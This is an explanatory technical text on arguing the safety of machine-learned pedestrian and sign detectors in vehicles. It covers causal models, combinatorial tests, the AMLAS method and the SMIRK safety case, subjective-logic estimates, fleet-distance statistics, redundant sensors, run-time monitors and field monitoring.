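Suppose a detector misses 14% of people in rain and 4% in dry weather, whether or not they carry an umbrella. If 80% of people with umbrellas are in rain, but only 10% of people without them are, the detector misses 12% of the first group and 5% of the second. An engineer who looks only at the correlation between umbrellas and misses might collect more pictures of umbrellas. With a causal model, the engineer would work on detection in rain instead, and would expect a miss rate of 4% rather than 12% for people using umbrellas as sunshades in a sunny city.

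Such a model can also reduce two of the five gaps. It can identify attributes that jointly affect the detector and are therefore worth testing in larger combinations. If it includes the probability of ice in each season, it can also give an icy street in July much less weight than one in January.

A causal model can't account for a cause it leaves out. Suppose a detector misses objects in rain because of drops on the camera lens, not the rain in the air. A model without lens drops would then predict no problem on a dry day when a lorry sprays the camera from a puddle. Zou and colleagues aim to close the semantic gap in safety requirements, and they illustrate their method with hazard analysis for automated driving. Such examples can show how to use a causal model, but they can't show that it is complete.

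### Where a list can be enough

*Deep Nets* (2018), an essay on the limits of deep learning in computer vision, argues that engineers can test for the worst cases if they can identify a task's failure modes and if these depend on few factors. It gives the example of stereo matching, for which researchers had already isolated the hazards. It argues that such a short list of hazards is very hard to find for most visual tasks.

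Some practical tasks meet the condition. Burton and Herd cite a 2021 safety argument for a simple machine-learned function, which its developers found convincing. The developers relied on properties of the environment and the model that they knew with high certainty, and they used a much simpler kind of model than a deep network.

A camera above a conveyor belt might be another such case. With four kinds of parcel, three orientations and two lamp settings, there are 24 cells. If the detector finds the parcel in all 299 independent images from a cell, its miss rate there is below 1% with 95% confidence, so testing every cell this way takes 7,176 images. Engineers can also keep conditions within the listed attributes by putting a hood over the belt to block daylight, fixing the lamps in place, and installing a gate that rejects any parcel of the wrong size.

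An airport taxiway is in between, because its signs follow a standard and its operator controls who may enter. A carmaker can restrict where its vehicles go, but on an open road it can't stop someone from crossing in front of them with a wardrobe on a trolley.

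## How the results are used in a safety case

No list of attributes can be complete for an open road, so test results can only be part of the argument for releasing a detector. The rest has to come from the vehicle's design and from what its makers learn once it is in use. A safety case combines all three so that an assessor can trace each claim to its evidence and find the assumptions behind it.

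### Four categories of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for a machine-learning system into four categories. The last column of the table places the three methods in them.

| Category | Examples | Contribution of the three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Pass rate on a representative test set | None directly |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies | Distribution of errors, robustness, response to each kind of scene | Visual analytics, combinatorial tests, altered test images |
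| Operation-time measures | Plausibility checks, comparison with radar, lower speed in bad weather | None |
| Design-time measures | Better training data, another architecture, a narrower operating domain | Augmentation for training, guided by the other two methods |

Suppose the three methods find that a pedestrian detector misses 26% of people in dark clothes at night, fails 12 of 210 combinatorial tests, and loses a third of its average precision in artificial snow. None of these results is a failure rate on the road. The first doesn't account for the share of pedestrians who wear dark clothes at night. The second gives icy and dry streets about equal weight, regardless of how common each is. How much the third matters on the road depends on how often it snows and how closely the artificial snow resembles real snow.

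Burton argues that no category is normally convincing by itself. A pass rate on representative tests predicts failures on the road only if the tests include the conditions that trigger them, and engineers need the second category to identify those conditions. In Burton's scheme, each relevant property of the model has to reach a target value, and the operation-time measures have to catch a required share of the remaining errors. Engineers then infer that the whole system is safe enough. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants enough evidence to make it as small as possible.

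### AMLAS and the stop sign

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the argument while the model is being developed. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain its six stages using a detector for stop signs:

1. Scope: derive the detector's requirements from the vehicle's hazards. It has to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
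2. Model requirements: translate these into measures that suit a learned model. Here, mean average precision must be at least 0.90 under all listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.
3. Data: specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, in separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Training: record each design decision and choose among the candidate models, for example by weighing missed signs against false ones.
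5. Verification: test the chosen model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Deployment: repeat the tests on the vehicle's own hardware, and monitor whether the assumptions still hold in use.

Each stage comes with a template for part of the argument. In these templates, a claim such as "the data meet the completeness requirement" appears above the report that supports it, with the assumptions next to the claim.

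The second stage is a weak point in the example. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs and records 50 frames of each. A detector that never detects five of the signs still detects a sign in 95% of the 5,000 frames, and readers can't tell from average precision that the misses all belong to the same five signs. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three original requirements. Testing those requirements directly, sign by sign, may be simpler.

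Combinatorial testing can be used in the third stage. The six listed conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the example requires images of every viable one. Covering only the 183 pairs of values would take at least 16 images. In the example, engineers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They may also use augmentation in the fifth stage, for difficult scenes that they cannot photograph. Using the same augmentation program in both stages could inflate the result, as in the fog study.

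The verification set deliberately contains a higher proportion of hard cases than the road does, so it tests whether the detector meets a requirement under difficult conditions and does not estimate a failure rate. In an illustrative fog test, the detector's score falls below 0.90 once the artificial fog exceeds a strength of 0.5. To use this result, engineers have to show that fog in the operating domain stays below that strength, which requires relating the program's fog scale to visibility in metres.

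### A claim about pedestrians in the dark

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector and publishes the whole safety case. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. A radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds, and a network from the YOLO family then checks whether the object is a pedestrian. At the maximum speed of 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so most requirements apply to pedestrians within 80 metres.

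The detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A separate requirement limits runs of misses. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

For each of eight human figures, the simulator runs 616 scenarios, including every combination of the chosen speeds, crossing angles and distances. The scenarios therefore cover these attributes completely, but not the full range of people. The developers train on three adult figures and keep a child, a construction worker and a woman in business clothes for the final test. This is much harder for the detector than a random split, which would put the same figures in both the training and test sets, but three figures are still very few.

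SMIRK's operating domain is limited to clear daylight. Suppose a company wants to claim that its own detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres in every listed combination of light and clothing, including dark clothes on unlit roads. With invented numbers, the argument might develop as follows:

1. The dataset requirement asks for every pair of values of the ten scene attributes used by Gladisch and colleagues, and for at least 400 people in each combination of light and clothing. As in SMIRK, each labelled box must enclose the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary.
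2. The coverage check finds 319 of the 321 pairs. Both missing pairs involve icy streets, so the company excludes ice from the operating domain. The vehicle now needs a way to recognise ice.
3. The slice search shows that the detector misses only 4% of all pedestrians but 52 of the 400 in dark clothes on unlit roads, or 13%. The claim is false.
4. The company retrains the detector with newly recorded night scenes and darkened daytime images. It now misses 20 of the same 400 people, or 5%. This is encouraging, but the engineers chose the new images after studying these failures.
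5. A fresh test uses 1,000 people in dark clothes, recorded on unlit roads in other towns. The company fixed this number in advance, so nobody could stop at a convenient moment. The detector misses 55 of them, or 5.5%. The upper 95% confidence limit is about 6.8%, just inside the requirement.

The company also has to repeat the tests for the other groups, because retraining can make the detector worse at detecting some of them. If the detector passes every test, the claim is well supported for people and roads like those in the tests.

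Some labels may still be wrong, and the other towns may resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the country. Someone in dark clothes may also be doing something unusual, such as pushing a wardrobe. The claim is about single images, so the braking function needs a further argument about consecutive misses. The five steps also don't measure how often the car will meet such people.

### What standards ask of datasets

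ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much like a vehicle component, with a life cycle that runs from requirements and design to verification, validation and maintenance. It also calls for a safety analysis of how shortcomings in the dataset could lead to a hazard. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to show that their data are complete and representative for the operational design domain, and to keep test data separate from training data.

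Neither document sets a coverage percentage that is enough for every detector. In the example above, the company had to choose pairs rather than triples and 400 people rather than 4,000, and an assessor can challenge both choices.

### Including doubts in the estimate

Engineers usually describe such doubts in words, next to the measured figure. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, include them in the figure with subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps a separate account of what nobody knows. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r passed tests and s failed ones, they are

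belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The estimated pass rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. Half is the usual choice when there is no evidence either way.

Doubt about the evidence then weakens the opinion. Belief and disbelief are each multiplied by the trust in the evidence, and the amount removed is added to uncertainty.

Suppose a detector must pass at least 98% of its tests and passes 39,800 of 40,000, or 99.5%. Engineers check 1,000 of the labels and find three errors, which gives a trust in the labels of 997 ÷ 1,002, or 0.995. They also judge that the test set represents the operating domain well but not perfectly, and set their trust in its representativeness at 0.99.

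| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.0000 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Doubt about labels | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Doubt about representativeness | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The final estimate of 98.76% is above the 98% target, but the lower end of the interval is not, so the engineers cannot confidently claim to have met the target. The final opinion is as uncertain as one based on about 131 tests. Running 400,000 tests instead of 40,000 would hardly reduce this uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the two doubts. Checking more labels or recording scenes in more places would reduce it more.

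The weak point is the 0.99 trust in the test set, which is judged, not measured. Lowering it to 0.95 reduces the estimate to 96.8%. The method discounts failures as well as successes, so lower trust can raise the upper end of the interval. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well these intervals match the real uncertainty.

The paper's example uses a traffic-sign classifier that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. Allowing for the small sample and for errors in the classifier's confidence scores reduces the lower limit of the interval to 94%. Adjusting for combinatorial coverage reduces it further, to 91% if 99% of combinations are covered and to 70% if 90% are covered.

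Such a discount can be badly misleading. Most of the pairs missing from the Cityscapes training images involve labels that never change, so their absence doesn't justify such a large discount. Conversely, a dataset with every pair gets no discount even if most triples are missing. Coverage figures are better evidence when engineers list the missing combinations and explain why each one matters or doesn't.

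### How far a car would have to drive

A company could also skip the tests and count collisions. Suppose it wants to show that its cars drive at least 3.85 million km between collisions on average. If collisions occur at random at a constant rate, the probability of driving d km without one is

P(no collision) = e^(−d/m)

where m is the average distance between collisions. To reject every average below 3.85 million km with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% when m is 3.85 million. The distance is then

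d = −ln(0.05) × 3.85 million km ≈ 3 × 3.85 million km

or about 11.5 million km without a collision. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 300 km a day would need more than a year. If one collision occurs on the way, the distance rises to about 18 million km. If the company retrains the detector, the earlier distance no longer counts in full, unless it can show that the new version is at least as safe.

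Structured tests find many weaknesses far sooner than fleet driving does. Suppose a dangerous kind of scene occurs once every 5 million km and the detector fails in 20% of such scenes. In 11.5 million km, the fleet would meet about two of them and have a 37% chance of observing at least one failure. With 14 independent test images of the same kind of scene, the chance is 95%. Engineers can also repeat the test after every change to the model.

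Engineers can only create images of a scene they already know about, and the images don't show whether it occurs once every 5 million km or once every 50,000. Distance driven provides evidence about how often scenes occur and about scenes nobody listed, but only for the roads and seasons in which the cars drove. A safety case needs evidence from both the images and the driving, and even together they may not support a rate as low as one failure in a billion demands.

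### Redundant sensors

When testing cannot show that a detector misses few enough people, other parts of the vehicle have to compensate. A radar does not need light, so it may well detect a person the camera misses in the dark. If the radar and the camera each miss 2% of people independently, a car that brakes when either one detects something fails to brake for 0.04% of them. Something that impairs both sensors at once, such as heavy spray, can make the true figure much higher.

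The benefit also depends on how the signals are combined. SMIRK brakes only if the radar finds an object and the camera identifies a pedestrian. If each sensor again misses 2% of people, such a system would miss about 4%, but it brakes less often when no pedestrian is there.

This design makes sense for a driver assistance system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* rates missed pedestrians as the more severe hazard, but an attentive driver can still brake for them, while nobody can counteract a sudden stop. A driverless car has no driver to brake, so the same design would be hard to justify there.

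### Run-time monitors

A monitor checks the detector while the car is driving and triggers a response if something looks wrong. Some monitors check whether the car is leaving its operating domain, for example by comparing its position with a map or reading a rain sensor. Others look for images unlike those in the training data.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn that a detector can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. They recommend judging a monitor by how many of the detector's wrong outputs it catches. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 200 images, 60 of which are unfamiliar. A monitor that recognises 95% of unfamiliar images would catch about 57 of the 200 misses, or 29%. An engineer who reported 95% in the safety case as the share of errors caught would overstate that share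 more than threefold.

Measured results for hard cases are modest. Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains an out-of-place object. At the rates Ronecker and colleagues measured in simulation, their monitor for whole objects would raise about 460 false alarms for each correct one, and GPT-4o about 48. A car that braked at every alarm would be undrivable and probably dangerous.

How the vehicle responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a backup sensor can help when a camera is faulty. It helps less with an overturned truck, because the camera image is fine but the network hasn't learned what such a truck looks like. The detector cannot correctly classify an object of an unknown class, so the vehicle needs a response that doesn't depend on correct classification, such as slowing down for any obstacle.

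SMIRK's monitor uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce familiar images, and rejects a detection if the image looks too unfamiliar, so the car does not brake. This prevents the car from braking for a traffic cone, but the monitor could also reject a real pedestrian in unusual clothes. It therefore supports the claim about false alarms but may weaken the one about missed pedestrians.

### Field monitoring

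Once vehicles are on the road, their makers can check the assumptions behind the safety case. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the model's performance during use, from offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements are still suitable. Clinical use of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to revisit the hazard analysis.

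A carmaker can treat a surprise, such as the pickup truck towed backwards, in the same way. Engineers add the new condition to the list of attributes, search old recordings for similar scenes, and create tests that every later version of the software has to pass. They also have to ask why the original analysis missed it, since the answer may reveal other omissions.

Field data can also update the failure rate for each situation. Herd and colleagues propose running a detector in shadow mode, in which its outputs do not control the vehicle, and recording its successes and failures. In their BDD100K results, the detector found 65% of all labelled people but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Their estimate of the detection rate in that situation is 25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 44%. That whole range is well below 65%, so the detector probably has a real weakness there, provided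 that the 22 people do not come from just one or two drives.

Herd and colleagues combine the situations into one rate, weighting each by how often it occurs. The result is again 65%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty as the pooled estimate, because some situations have little data and their frequencies are not known exactly. An assessor who received only the pooled figure would think the rate far more certain than it is.

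A vehicle's software cannot always identify the driving situation with certainty. If it gives rain a probability of 80% and the detector misses someone, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the estimate for rain and 0.2 to the estimate for dry weather. Systematic mistakes in identifying the situation are more harmful than this uncertainty. When the team wrongly assigned successes and failures from clear days to fog at dawn, even a small share of these results visibly raised the estimate for fog, because there were few real observations to outweigh them.

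A missed pedestrian also leaves no box in the recording. To count the miss, the company needs either a second sensor that detected the person or someone who reviews the images. If it reviews only the scenes in which a monitor raised an alarm, it will not count the failures that the monitor missed, and the measured failure rate will be too low.
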